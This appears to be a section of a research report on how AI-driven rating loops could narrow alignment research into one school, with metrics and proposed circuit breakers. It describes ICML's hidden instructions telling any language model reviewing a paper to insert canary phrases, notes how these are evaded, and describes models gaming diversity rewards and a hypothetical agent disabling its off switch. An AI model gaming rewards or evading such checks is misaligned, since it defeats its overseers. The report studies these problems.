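*H* is the Shannon entropy, which other researchers have applied to agents' ideas and reviewers' ratings. With four schools at 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, *H* is 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 1.089, and the effective number of schools is about 3.0. If the shares become 85%, 10%, 3% and 2%, *H* falls to 0.552 and the effective number to about 1.7, although all four schools still exist.

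*Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) explains why the last step matters. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next item drawn, not the number of kinds. A forest with 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as one with eight, but their entropies are 4 and 3 bits, which the last step converts back to 16 and 8.

Other formulas give different weight to small schools. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives more weight to large schools and yields 2.4 and 1.4 for the two examples. A simple count gives four in both and changes only when a school disappears. The exponential of entropy weights each school by its share.

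The effective number of schools depends heavily on how people draw the boundaries between them. If we split every school into two equal halves, the number doubles. The works that Arb Research listed give 3.0 when we group them into four schools and 5.9 when we treat the eight agendas separately. A developer therefore has to choose the categories in advance and keep them, preferably after people from several schools have labeled the same sample of papers. The developer also needs enough papers to detect a change. With a random sample of 100, an estimate of 3.0 has a standard error of about 0.2, so a fall to 1.7 would be obvious but a fall to 2.8 would not.

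The whole field can also look more diverse than any of its parts. If two developers' agents each write for only one school, and the schools differ, the effective number of schools is 2 for the field but 1 for each agent. Jost recommends comparing such levels with effective numbers because raw indices can hide large differences. In a South American forest, most butterfly species clearly preferred either the canopy or the understory. A popular raw index put the average layer's share of the forest's diversity at 95%. Effective numbers put it at 59%, close to the 50% expected if the layers shared no species.

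The effective number of schools can fall for reasons other than lock-in. Researchers may have found good evidence against one school, or a discovery may have attracted newcomers to another. A single agent that writes 400 papers can also lower the number without changing anyone's mind, so it makes sense to calculate it separately for papers, staff and raters.

### Drift tests

Drift tests keep the papers the same, so any change in scores must come from the raters or the reward model. One version uses a reference panel, which is a fixed set of raters from several schools of thought. The developer keeps these raters out of the loop as much as possible. Every year, the panel and the current raters score the same papers without seeing each other's scores.

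The gap between the scores raters give to different schools is more informative than their average score, because some raters are more generous than others. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers built on GPT and Claude gave average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. Suppose the reference panel gives benchmark studies 6.2 and proofs 6.0, while the current raters give them 6.9 and 5.6. The current raters' gap is 1.3 points and the panel's is 0.2, so the current raters favor benchmark studies by an extra 1.1 points. If the two groups had the same gap a year earlier, at least one of them has drifted.

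The reference panel's judgments can drift too, since its members read the same journals as everyone else. Ratings recorded before the agents arrived can't change, but they don't cover new papers and may be wrong in light of new evidence. Comparing them with new ratings of the same papers is most reliable when no important result on the papers' questions has appeared since the first ratings.

In a second version, which needs no people, the developer runs the new reward model on an archive of old papers after each retraining. Ho and colleagues did much the same when they had all their reviewer models review the same set of held-out papers. Keeping the archived papers out of training doesn't remove every influence, because a new model will still train on later work that praises or ignores them.

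A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them matter. Suppose the average score gap between equally good papers from schools A and B grows from 0.405 to 0.608 to 0.912 over three successive models. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A's paper then rises from 60% to 64.8% to 71.3%. Each gap is 1.5 times the last, and under the assumptions of the repeated-round calculation, this ratio is the amplification exponent.

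Estimating the exponent this way takes many ratings. If each reward model were trained on 400 comparisons between the schools, the first ratio would have a standard error of about 0.46, too large to distinguish 1.5 from 1. With 4,000 comparisons per model, the error would be about 0.14. Running the reward models on more archived papers wouldn't reduce the error, because it comes from the ratings used to train them.

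A third version compares matched papers that differ only in school of thought. For example, one paper could present a finding about shutdown as a compliance rate, and another could present the same finding as evidence about a theorem's assumptions. If raters consistently score one higher, they are responding to the framing. Both papers need the same amount of rewriting by the same model, since rewriting alone can raise AI reviewers' scores.

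Matching has limits because nobody can turn a proof into an experiment and keep everything else the same. A developer could instead pair a theorem that a proof checker has accepted with an experiment that a rival laboratory has reproduced, but raters might still have good reasons to consider one more important. A gap in ratings that grows over several years is therefore better evidence of drift than a gap at one time.

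### Disagreement and rare criticisms

If raters from rival schools begin to agree without new evidence, the loop may be changing their standards. To measure this, a developer needs a record of each rater's school and at least two scores per paper, which raters give before any discussion. It can then calculate the average squared difference between two raters' scores, separately for same-school and different-school pairs.

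Disagreement within schools should be measured separately from disagreement between them because much disagreement is noise. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at a 2021 conference in which a paper's acceptance depended a lot on which reviewers it got. Suppose the average squared difference between two raters' scores is 2.5 when they belong to the same school and 4.0 when they don't. The extra 1.5 reflects the difference between schools. If the figures later become 2.4 and 2.6, the raters are about as noisy as before, but the schools now judge almost alike. Clearer instructions would probably lower both figures. If members of the smaller school left the panel, overall disagreement would fall even though nobody had changed their mind.

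Raters can also come to agree because of a good argument, especially in conceptual research, where experiments settle little. Interpreting their agreement therefore requires a dated record of new results and arguments, so that someone can check which of these came before the raters changed their views.

Rare criticisms may disappear before average scores change much. Researchers often look for this by measuring how similar reviews are, but these measures can reflect style instead of substance. The text embeddings that Baumann and colleagues used reflect both. The gap in similarity between AI and human reviews of the same paper grew when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, so standard summaries and praise don't explain it, though similar phrasing still could.

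*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) compares individual claims instead. A language model splits each review into single points and discards those that only restate the paper. For each remaining point, the method finds the closest match in AI reviews that gave the same paper the same score. AI reviewers tended to raise the same points, while human reviewers raised more unique ones. This remained true after a model polished the human reviews with instructions to keep every judgment. The method misclassified fewer than 3.5% of the polished reviews as fully AI-generated.

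The same procedure could track how many points only one reviewer raises, or how often anyone questions a particular assumption. It would need many reviews, because even a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of missing a criticism that appears in 1% of reviews. A criticism can become rare because authors have fixed the problem, so repeated reviews of archived papers are better evidence than reviews of new ones.

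AI reviewers don't necessarily miss more than people do, so a developer would have to measure its own raters. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more varied points than ChatGPT, and a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

### Newcomers' choices and citations

The loop's effect on people should appear in what newcomers choose to study. The most useful data would be which school of thought they prefer before they see which mentors have places, which they prefer a year later, and which AI tools they used to learn the field. Final placements are less useful because they mostly reflect which places were available.

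Applications also give a larger sample. If 12 of 120 fellows chose theory one year and 8 of 120 the next, the difference could easily be due to chance. The same proportions among 2,200 applicants would be about 220 and 147, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. But newcomers also follow jobs and funding, and they may have good reasons to think one school more promising. Asking them why they chose it would help, though people don't always notice what influenced them.

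Cross-school citation rates show whether researchers still use work from outside their own school. Measuring them requires a citation database and a school label for each paper. A school's share of its rival's citations should be divided by its share of recent papers, because a shrinking school will get fewer citations even if its rivals read it as closely as before. If school B writes 20% of recent papers and gets 5% of the citations in school A's papers, the ratio is 0.25. If those shares fall to 10% and 2.5%, the ratio is still 0.25, so A's researchers have not become more insular.

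A low ratio of cross-school citations is normal when schools work on different problems, so the trend matters more than the level. Measuring both directions helps because if school B's papers keep citing school A while A's papers stop citing B, A's researchers may no longer feel any need to answer B's arguments. Research agents could produce the same pattern if their search tools rank papers by popularity. Citations also respond slowly, since new papers have to be written and published first.

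### How much of the rating data AI has touched

A rising share of AI-assisted ratings is probably the earliest sign, because it shows how much of the data could carry a model's preferences back into training. This share is hard to measure for public reviews.

Three methods gave very different estimates of how much reviewers used AI at ICML 2026. The text detector that Kim and colleagues used implied far more AI use under the ban than reviewers admitted in a survey. The conference also hid instructions in submitted papers to catch reviewers who gave the files to a model against the rules. This flagged only about 1% of all reviews, according to Baumann and colleagues.

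Detectors also vary greatly in accuracy. When Duarte and colleagues compared several at settings where each wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, one caught about 96% of the fully AI-generated reviews and another caught 6%. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) classifies reviews as either human-written or AI-generated, and warns that its figures probably underestimate AI assistance because many reviews combine both. Changes in the detector or in the model reviewers use most could also create a false trend in measured AI use.

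A developer with a paid panel can get much better data by recording how each rater used AI: not at all, to understand the paper, to polish the text, or to form the judgment. Some of these uses affect the rating more than others. A high share of judgments formed with AI makes the drift tests more important, but it doesn't prove that standards have narrowed. King and Worthington's results suggest that the ratings might improve.

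### Statistical signals of tipping points

Researchers in ecology and climate science have looked for general signs that a system is about to change abruptly. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes signs that can appear as a system nears a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it shifts to a different state. The main one is that the system recovers more slowly from small shocks.

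In a simple version, a system's distance from its normal state in each period is a fraction *α* of its distance in the previous period, plus random noise. If *α* is 0.5, only 3% of a shock remains after five periods. If *α* is 0.9, 59% remains. The system's state also becomes more similar from one period to the next, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation, and its variance grows. With noise of variance *σ*², the total variance is

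*σ*² / (1 − *α*²),

so it is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5.

The repeated-round calculation has the same form because each round multiplies the logarithm of the leading school's odds by the amplification exponent, which corresponds to *α*. If the exponent rose gradually from 0.5 toward 1, a school that gained a lead by chance would lose it more and more slowly. In principle, researchers could notice this slowing before any lead became permanent.

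However, the signal depends on the system approaching the shift gradually. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) explains that systems may not slow down before a shift caused by random noise, a sudden shock or rapidly changing conditions. If a developer introduced a new training method and the exponent jumped from 0.5 to 1.5, there would be no slowing to detect.

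False alarms are a serious problem too. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, tested early warning signals on a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record. For each dataset, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing a threshold, then generated 500 artificial series from each model. When set to catch 90% of the approaching transitions, a test based on rising variance also raised false alarms in 49%, 81% or 93% of the stable series, depending on the dataset. Even at the 49% rate, if one field in ten were heading for lock-in, only about 17% of alarms would be correct.

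A test that compared the two fitted models directly did much better on the ice-core record, which had 121 data points, making no errors. On the water-flea data, which had 16 points, it still had a 35% false-alarm rate. More data and a good model of the process can therefore help a lot, but conditions here were favorable because the artificial series followed the test's assumptions.

Results from real ecosystems are less encouraging. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested several methods on plankton records from nine lakes. Most indicators did no better than chance, and the results depended on how the researchers processed the data. The best general approach classified 71% of yearly cases correctly, with a wide margin of error. On monthly data, one version of a machine-learning model correctly classified 92%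 of the series that were heading for a transition but only 20% of those that were not.

*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show these signals but never have an abrupt transition. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that researchers who study only systems that have already changed will find warning signals unusually often, even where the change was pure chance. Looking for the signals in fields already known to have narrowed, such as Alzheimer's research, would risk the same mistake.

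Alignment research doesn't have enough data for these methods. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that each estimate should use at least 30 to 50 observations, and researchers often use half of the series for each estimate, which implies a series of 60 to 100 observations. Arb Research's annual reviews would supply only three. Even with two model releases a year, 60 rounds of the loop would take 30 years. Monthly paper counts would provide 60 observations in five years, but they would cover only about ten rounds.

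The measurements would also have to stay consistent. In ecology, a new sensor can create a false trend, and a new model for sorting papers into schools could do the same here. A rapid increase in papers would make monthly shares less noisy, which could hide a real rise in variance.

A more practical way to use the same idea is to disturb the system slightly and measure how fast it recovers, as Scheffer and colleagues suggest. A developer could add extra ratings in favor of one school for a single round, run several more rounds, and compare the results with an undisturbed copy. If the added lead halved each round, the exponent would be about 0.5, and if it grew, above 1. Unlike an ecologist with one lake, the developer could repeat the experiment on many copies. However, the raters would have to be models, so the experiment would not measure the slower effects on reviewers and newcomers.

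### Which signs would appear first

The ranking below reflects how early each sign would appear and how well it would distinguish the loop from other causes. It is a judgment based on each sign's place in the loop and the data it needs, because nobody has compared these signs in a field that later locked in.

| Rank | Sign | First visible | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New reward model's scores for archived papers | Next retraining | Good for detecting change, if there are enough ratings |
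| 2 | Scores for matched papers | Next retraining or panel | Good for framing, weaker for different kinds of work |
| 3 | Current raters against a reference panel | Next panel | Fairly good, but the reference panel can drift |
| 4 | Effective number of schools in an agent's open-ended proposals | After training on ratings | Fairly good, if compared with the agent before training |
| 5 | Falling disagreement between schools | One or two panels | Moderate |
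| 6 | Loss of rare criticisms | One or two panels | Moderate for claims, poor for text similarity |
| 7 | Share of rating data touched by AI | Before any narrowing | Poor as evidence of narrowing |
| 8 | Newcomers' choice of school | One to three years | Poor to moderate |
| 9 | Effective number of schools in published papers | Several years | Good description, but weak evidence of the cause |
| 10 | Cross-school citation | Several years | Poor to moderate |
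| 11 | Tipping-point statistics | After decades of data | Very poor |

The top four signs are also among the easiest for a developer to measure, but outsiders can't measure most of them without access to the reward model and the raters. Outsiders would mainly see the later signs, and by then a correction would take stronger evidence.

### Testing whether the agreement is justified

Almost all of these signs could also appear if one school had won the argument. To tell lock-in from justified agreement, we can check whether the agreement came after results that members of the losing school accept.

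To test whether convergence on one school was justified, researchers can first list who belonged to each school at an early date, including people who later left the field. They then list the results that supposedly settled the matter, with dates, and anonymously ask the losing school's original members whether each result is valid and whether it counts against their approach. If most say yes to both, and the school shrank only after the results appeared, the convergence is probably justified. The case is stronger if both schools wrote down beforehand what each result would mean.

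How the shares changed also matters. Suppose a panel of 100 goes from 60/40 to 80/20 in favor of school A over school B. If 16 of the 20 additional raters for A are former members of B who cite an experiment that B's remaining members also accept, the evidence probably caused the shift. If newcomers trained on the agent's papers replaced 16 members of B, and the people they replaced still reject the supposed refutation, lock-in is more plausible.

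Researchers can be stubborn, so a losing school's refusal to accept a result doesn't prove the result is weak. The most persuadable members may have left the school early, so the survey has to include people who left. Others may agree publicly because they need jobs or grants. When the two schools dispute a result, people from a third school can check whether the experiment was fair, though they may have their own preferences.

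The negative results on sparse autoencoders came close to passing this test, because a team that had worked on the method published them. Agent foundations would be harder to judge, because it could shrink without any result against it if nobody knew how to make progress on its problems. The drift tests can help here. If raters' scores for the same old proofs stayed level while researchers moved to other work, the researchers may have left for practical reasons. If the scores fell and nobody could name a result or argument that explained the fall, lock-in would be the more likely explanation.

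## Circuit breakers and what each would cost

A circuit breaker is an intervention, agreed in advance, that weakens or stops the loop when a warning sign passes a threshold. Nobody has tried one on such a loop in alignment research, so the evidence comes from training experiments on other tasks, grant lotteries, one large conference and stock exchanges.

### Ratings: a fixed, balanced panel

The most direct remedy is to stop the loop from choosing all of its own raters. Suppose a fixed panel, half from school A and half from school B, supplies a fraction *f* of the ratings. The other raters still mirror the last round's output. If A's share of that output is *s*, its share of the votes is

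*v* = *f*/2 + (1 − *f*)·*s*.

The panel therefore shrinks A's lead over an even split by a factor of 1 − *f* before training amplifies it. Near an even split, a round multiplies the lead by *a*(1 − *f*), where *a* is the amplification exponent. The lead fades if this product is below 1, which requires

*f* > 1 − 1/*a*.

The panel has to supply more than a third of the ratings if the exponent is 1.5, more than half if it is 2, and more than 80% if it is 5. The table shows A's share of the output at an exponent of 1.5, starting from 60%.

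| Panel's share of ratings | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 71.3% | 79.7% | 100% |
| 20% | 61.9% | 64.0% | 66.5% | 92% |
| 40% | 58.9% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 55.6% | 54.2% | 50% |

A panel that is too small still helps, because it leaves B with 8% of the output instead of none. A large enough panel works even if it is introduced late. If A already had 95% and a balanced panel then took over half the ratings, A's share would fall to 81%, 72% and 66% in the next three rounds. Outside evidence of a fixed strength can't work this late, because the loop's push toward A eventually outgrows it.

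The one-third result depends on every new model starting out evenly balanced. If the starting model carried over half of the last round's lead, measured in log odds, the panel would have to supply more than two-thirds of the ratings. If it carried over the whole lead, a panel that supplied every rating could stop the lead from growing but couldn't shrink it. A developer who balanced the panel but ignored the training data could easily conclude that balanced panels don't work.

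The panel also slows justified convergence. Suppose A is better, and evidence doubles its odds in every round. If half the ratings come from a panel whose members always vote for their own school, A's share stops at about 86%. The panel's protection keeps the other 14% from A, and that share would be smaller if the panel's members changed their minds when the evidence changed.

The workload looks manageable. Ye and Benton's most efficient grader matched the full gain with roughly 10,000 expert verdicts. A third of those is about 3,300, and if agent foundations had a quarter of the panel's seats, a dozen theorists would each judge about 70 proposals. A developer with fewer theorists could give each of their votes more weight, but that would also amplify each person's quirks.

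Deciding what "balanced" means is harder. Four rules that all sound fair produce very different panels when applied to Arb Research's figures for the four schools. The staff row uses the midpoints of Arb's ranges, counts "more than 500" as 500, and leaves out agendas without an estimate.

| Rule for dividing seats | Iterative alignment | Mechanistic interpretability | Debate | Agent foundations |
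|---|---|---|---|---|
| By staff | 67% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| By listed works | 14% | 59% | 8% | 20% |
| Equal seats for each school | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Equal seats for each agenda | 12.5% | 25% | 25% | 37.5% |

Whoever decides how to divide a panel's seats among schools of thought largely determines the outcome. A developer has an interest in favoring the methods its own teams use, and a large funder in favoring the groups it already supports. Giving each school equal seats also rewards schools for splitting in two, and a fixed list excludes schools that don't exist yet, so a permanent panel could lock in the field's current divisions.

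A minimum share of raters for each school would be easier to defend than exact balance. Each school could nominate its own raters, and people from several schools could agree on the rule for admitting new raters before anyone sees the ratings. The choices would still be somewhat arbitrary, but people could argue about them openly, which is harder when a developer hires whoever is available.

### Training: rewarding variety

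A developer can also keep the same raters and change what training rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight answers to each prompt. A classifier grouped answers with the same meaning. Each answer's reward was its quality score multiplied by a measure of how many of the other answers differed from it.

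In theory, this would stop a majority from growing. Suppose proposals from school A get a quality score of 0.6 and those from B get 0.4, matching the schools' shares of the votes, and the classifier can tell the schools apart. If A has a share *s* of the output, its proposals differ from a fraction 1 − *s* of the others and get a reward of 0.6(1 − *s*), while B's get 0.4*s*. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training favors A until the two rewards are equal, at *s* = 0.6. This corresponds to an exponent of 1, so A's majority stays the same size.

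The method worked well on ordinary requests. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers on a test of variety. Training on quality alone reduced this to 2.08, while the new reward gave 5.49. The new reward also produced better answers, with a win rate of 55.2% on a standard test of instruction following, compared with 48.7% after quality-only training. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) also reports more variety without a loss of quality, measuring variety by how much space the answers' embeddings span.

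Results on research tasks are less encouraging. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a model answers each prompt in six numbered roles. Training rewards an answer for differing from the one most similar to it, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the untrained model's answers. When the model proposed hypotheses to explain a dataset, the average distance between its answers rose from 0.144 to 0.547, and quality fell slightly. But when it drafted the title and abstract of a future paper from a list of earlier ones, a task closer to what a research agent does, the distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176. One version of Li and colleagues' method reached a distance of 0.541 on the drafting task, but its quality score dropped from 4.25 to 2.33.

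Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) had more success with research proposals in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, without directly rewarding variety across proposals. Their agent could search the literature, simulate a debate with other experts or challenge an assumption, and for each action it chose how far to depart from convention. Training rewarded the final proposal for novelty, feasibility and relevance. Across 491 topics, the effective number of research-idea types rose from about 5.2 to 6.6 out of seven. When the researchers also rewarded the intermediate steps, the number reached only about 6.0.

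Those types describe how an idea arises, so they are not schools. Language models also supplied the rewards and most of the evaluation, and the citation-trained judge that Tong and colleagues built measured impact. An agent could do well on all of these tests and still propose nothing a theorist would find useful.

Rewards for variety are also easy to game. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, tried 13 ways to keep groups of chatting models from converging. Only reinforcement learning for diversity significantly increased the difference between separate runs, and it did so by making the models produce different repetitive nonsense in each run. The models had no task and no new information, so the result may have little bearing on agents that run experiments, but it shows why a developer has to read the outputs as well as the score.

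A research agent could game a diversity reward in less obvious ways. It could run the same compliance test on six models and describe each run differently, or label an ordinary benchmark study "agent foundations". *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), which rewards uncommon strategies for optimization problems, guards against relabeling by checking the declared strategy against the program the model wrote. A proof checker could confirm that a paper contains a valid theorem, but people would have to judge whether the theorem is relevant to agents.

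Multiplying quality by variety can also favor bad work, as *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose answers X and Y are both correct and Z is wrong. A model that gives X 95% of the time and Y 5% is always right, but its average score is 0.095. A model that gives X and Y 25% of the time each and Z the other 50% scores 0.375.

A quality bar prevents some of this, but it reintroduces the raters' taste. If the reward model gives low scores to proofs without experiments, those proofs may never pass the bar and so get no reward for being different. Diversity training therefore can't replace a balanced panel. It mainly helps when raters consider several schools acceptable and only slightly prefer one.

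Making the model more random doesn't seem to work. Kargupta and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and He and colleagues all tried higher randomness settings, and none got a reliable increase in the variety of ideas. He and colleagues did better by giving rarely used kinds of edit a higher chance of selection and rejecting near-copies of recent edits. The loss of distinct kinds of edit fell from 68% to 28%, and the agents kept almost 99% of their gain on the score they were optimizing. This method is more active than assigning starting directions or filtering for novelty, but someone still has to list the kinds of edit.

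### Data: labels and dated archives

Neither remedy does much to correct a starting model that already favors one school of thought. To correct that, a developer needs to know where the training data came from. Each rating could be labeled with its date, the rater's school, the version of the agent that produced the work, and how the rater used AI. Papers and reviews could have similar labels.

If ratings are dated, a developer can rebuild a reward model from a point before the drift began. Suppose A's share has grown from 60% to 71.3% over two rounds at an exponent of 1.5, and evidence now favors B strongly enough to divide A's odds by 1.5 each round. A's share will still grow, because it is above 69.2%, the highest share at which evidence of that strength can stop the growth. If the developer goes back one round, to 64.8%, the same evidence lowers A's share to 62.4% and then 58.8% over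 the next two rounds.

Without new evidence or a lower exponent, a rollback only delays the drift, because the rebuilt model would drift again at the same speed. A rollback also removes whatever the raters learned after the date it restores. If a valid experiment refuted a method last year, ratings from the year before will still favor that method. The developer would have to use a record of results and arguments to separate recent changes that have a traceable reason from those that don't.

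Storing an archive of past ratings costs little. The larger burdens are on the raters' time and privacy, since a public record of who favored which school could affect someone's next job. An independent archive could hold the names separately. The archive also has to exist before anyone needs it, because a developer that has already mixed ratings from five panels into one file, without dates, can't recover the first panel's judgments.

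Labels can also be wrong, especially if people are punished for honesty, as with the ICML reviewers who used AI despite a ban. A developer that pays its raters whether or not they used AI would probably get more truthful labels than a conference that punishes reviewers for using it.

Rolling back the reward model also leaves later papers in circulation and in the next model's training text. Removing them would be much more drastic, because most are probably sound and people have already built on them. Keeping a copy of an older starting model is simpler, though it would have less knowledge and might be too weak for current research.

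### Grants: lotteries and reserved money

Funders can make entry to the field depend less on the majority's taste by using a partial lottery. Reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder picks at random among some or all of those. The British Academy has used this method for small research grants since 2022 to reduce the work for assessors and applicants and leave less room for unconscious bias.

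Interim results from four rounds looked promising. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, the share of applicants who were not white rose from 25% to 35%, and their share of winners rose from 19% to 34%. Winners resembled applicants, as expected from a lottery. The change in who applied matters more, because people who expect reviewers to dislike their work may not apply at all. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed.

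The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) had less clear results with a partly random scheme. Its *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found biased outcomes against some minority groups in both the new scheme and its predecessors, and described the evidence about which was more biased as hard to interpret.

These results are about applicants' backgrounds, and schools of thought might behave differently. Suppose B submits 20% of the fundable proposals and wins 5% of the grants because most reviewers belong to A. If the funder awards half the grants by lottery, B's share rises to 12.5%. It reaches 20% only if the lottery covers every grant. So a lottery can stop a funder from enlarging a majority, but it can't restore a school that few people still apply to join. A lottery also fails if A's reviewers consider B's proposals unfundable.

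The drawback is that some excellent proposals lose to adequate ones. This matters less where reviewers can't reliably rank the good proposals anyway, as may be true of conceptual alignment research, than where a trusted test separates strong methods from weak ones.

Some reforms could make lock-in more likely. RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience* says the government will extend distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, to all of the UK's national research councils. This may ease the shortage of reviewers, but in a field with one large school, most reviewers would come from that school.

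A stronger remedy is to reserve resources for approaches outside the largest school. A funder could set aside 10% of its alignment budget, or a developer could set aside 10% of its agents' computing time. The second option is cheaper and quicker because nobody has to change jobs, though the agents would still need instructions and judges from a neglected school. I know of no trial of either option in alignment research, and the grant lotteries above don't test them.

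Like diversity rewards, a reserve can fail if people relabel their work to qualify, and it can also protect a school from criticism it ought to answer. Fixed terms would help. A school might get five years of support, after which people from other schools would judge its progress by standards it set at the start. The large donors who already fund much of the field could set up a reserve without anyone's permission, although a reserve with one donor is only as independent as that donor's advisers.

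### Conferences: rules on AI reviewing

Conferences influence both the reviewers and the data. For its 2026 meeting, ICML let authors either require reviews written without AI or allow reviewers to use it within limits. Authors chose the ban on AI for 29.4% of main-track papers. According to Kim and colleagues, half the reviewers were willing to follow either policy, a third preferred to use AI and 16% preferred the ban.

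The ban was a weak circuit breaker. When the conference randomly assigned reviewers to a policy, the share of reviews that a detector classified as fully human-written was only 13 percentage points higher under the ban.

ICML did try to enforce the ban, with the hidden instructions mentioned earlier. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), these told any language model that read a paper to include two particular phrases in its review. The organizers drew the phrases from a list of 170,000, so a chance match was extremely unlikely. They found 795 reviews that broke the ban and rejected 497 papers connected with the reviewers responsible.

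The method catches little more than careless copying, since a reviewer can remove the instruction or rewrite the result. It also wasted reviewers' work and created more for editors, because some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews and editors had to replace reviews that the conference deleted. Agarwal and colleagues did not judge whether the offending reviews were any good.

The ban also barely changed average scores, but it could have raised scores for some schools and lowered them for others. ICML could check by labeling the papers by school and comparing scores under the two policies again, at almost no extra cost.

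Rules about what AI may decide are probably more useful than a ban. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference. Four models accepted nearly all of the papers and the other two accepted about two-thirds, while the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. All six models are now old, and better instructions might have made them stricter. But a reward model trained on such scores would learn very little about which papers are good.

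AAAI kept scores out of its AI reviews for 2026. Even so, Verma reports that about one in seven committee members and chairs who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation. About half said the AI had found problems people would have missed. To catch those problems and still get an independent human judgment, a conference could ask reviewers to record a score before they see the AI's comments.

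NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, is testing a different approach in 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, to use a model through the conference's own interface with little guidance, or to use it with more structure. An official interface could also record how reviewers used the model, which would provide the labels needed for later training data. Paying reviewers for careful work and auditing a sample, as in Liu and colleagues' game, would complement such rules but cost much more.

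### Outside checks: scoring predictions

The loop would have less power if research agents earned part of their reward from events that no rater controls. A developer could ask agents from rival schools to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run, then score the predictions afterward. With the Brier score, a common choice, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 or 0. If an agent believes an event has probability *p* and states *q*, its expected penalty is

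*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is lowest at *q* = *p*. The agent therefore does best by stating what it believes.

Prediction is a useful test because raters' taste can be a poor guide to what works. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people and models which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. On language-processing ideas, experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing, while a system trained on past results was right 64.4% of the time.

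The main drawback is the number of experiments required. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, school A always predicts 60%, and school B always predicts 40%. A's average advantage is only 0.04 points per experiment, and the results are noisy, so A's lead takes about 100 independent experiments to reach two standard errors. Schools that disagree more strongly need fewer. The schools also have to agree on which experiments count, or each will choose questions it expects to do well on.

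Such agreements are possible but don't always settle the argument. In a large project on consciousness, supporters of two rival theories agreed on predictions and had independent laboratories test them. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, challenged important claims of both theories, and neither side gave up its theory. Still, everyone could see which predictions had failed, which a panel's ratings can't show.

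Iterative alignment would probably do best under this system, because its researchers already run many quick tests on current models. Mechanistic interpretability could also do well if understanding a model's internals helped researchers predict its behavior in new situations. Debate researchers could predict how often judges reach the right answer, but their long-run claim is about questions no judge can check.

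Agent foundations would do worst, because its theorists often can't test their predictions soon. Those who proved the result about off switches can't test it on agents that rewrite themselves until such agents exist. They could make a conditional prediction, such as that an agent will disable the switch once it can edit a certain part of its own code, but it might not be scored for years. Meanwhile, a developer that relied heavily on prediction would move resources away from them. Developers should therefore use predictions to choose between schools only on questions where both schools make predictions, and theorists need some other source of support, such as the reserve.

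### Triggers agreed in advance

All of these measures would be hard to adopt in the middle of a dispute, when each school knows whether it would gain or lose. Agreeing on a trigger beforehand avoids this problem. Stock exchanges adopted similar triggers after the crash of October 1987. In the United States, trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

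A trading halt gives traders time to find out what is happening, but if they know what threshold triggers it, they can rush to sell before they are locked in. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that this could make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. This is known as the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this description. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, the market hit the first threshold, reopened, and reached the second within minutes. Regulators then suspended the rules. In March 2020, US markets hit the 7% threshold on four days but never reached 13% during trading. The wider gap between the US thresholds may have helped, though the two markets differed in many other ways.

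Statistical studies disagree too. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts in individual New York stocks with similar price movements that didn't lead to a halt. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230% higher and volatility 50% to 115% higher than after the comparison periods. This is evidence against a calming effect, although exchanges may halt trading when the news is unusually uncertain. Researchers have found signs of a magnet effect in Taiwan, but Abad and Pascual (2007) found none on the Spanish exchange, where hitting a price limit leads to a short auction.

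A developer could create its own magnet effect by rushing a large training run through just before the next measurement, if it knew that training would stop once the reward model's bias passed a certain level. To weaken this incentive, the balanced panel's share of the ratings could rise in steps as the bias grows, so that no single threshold gives the developer a reason to rush. An outside group could also choose the measurement dates and keep them secret.

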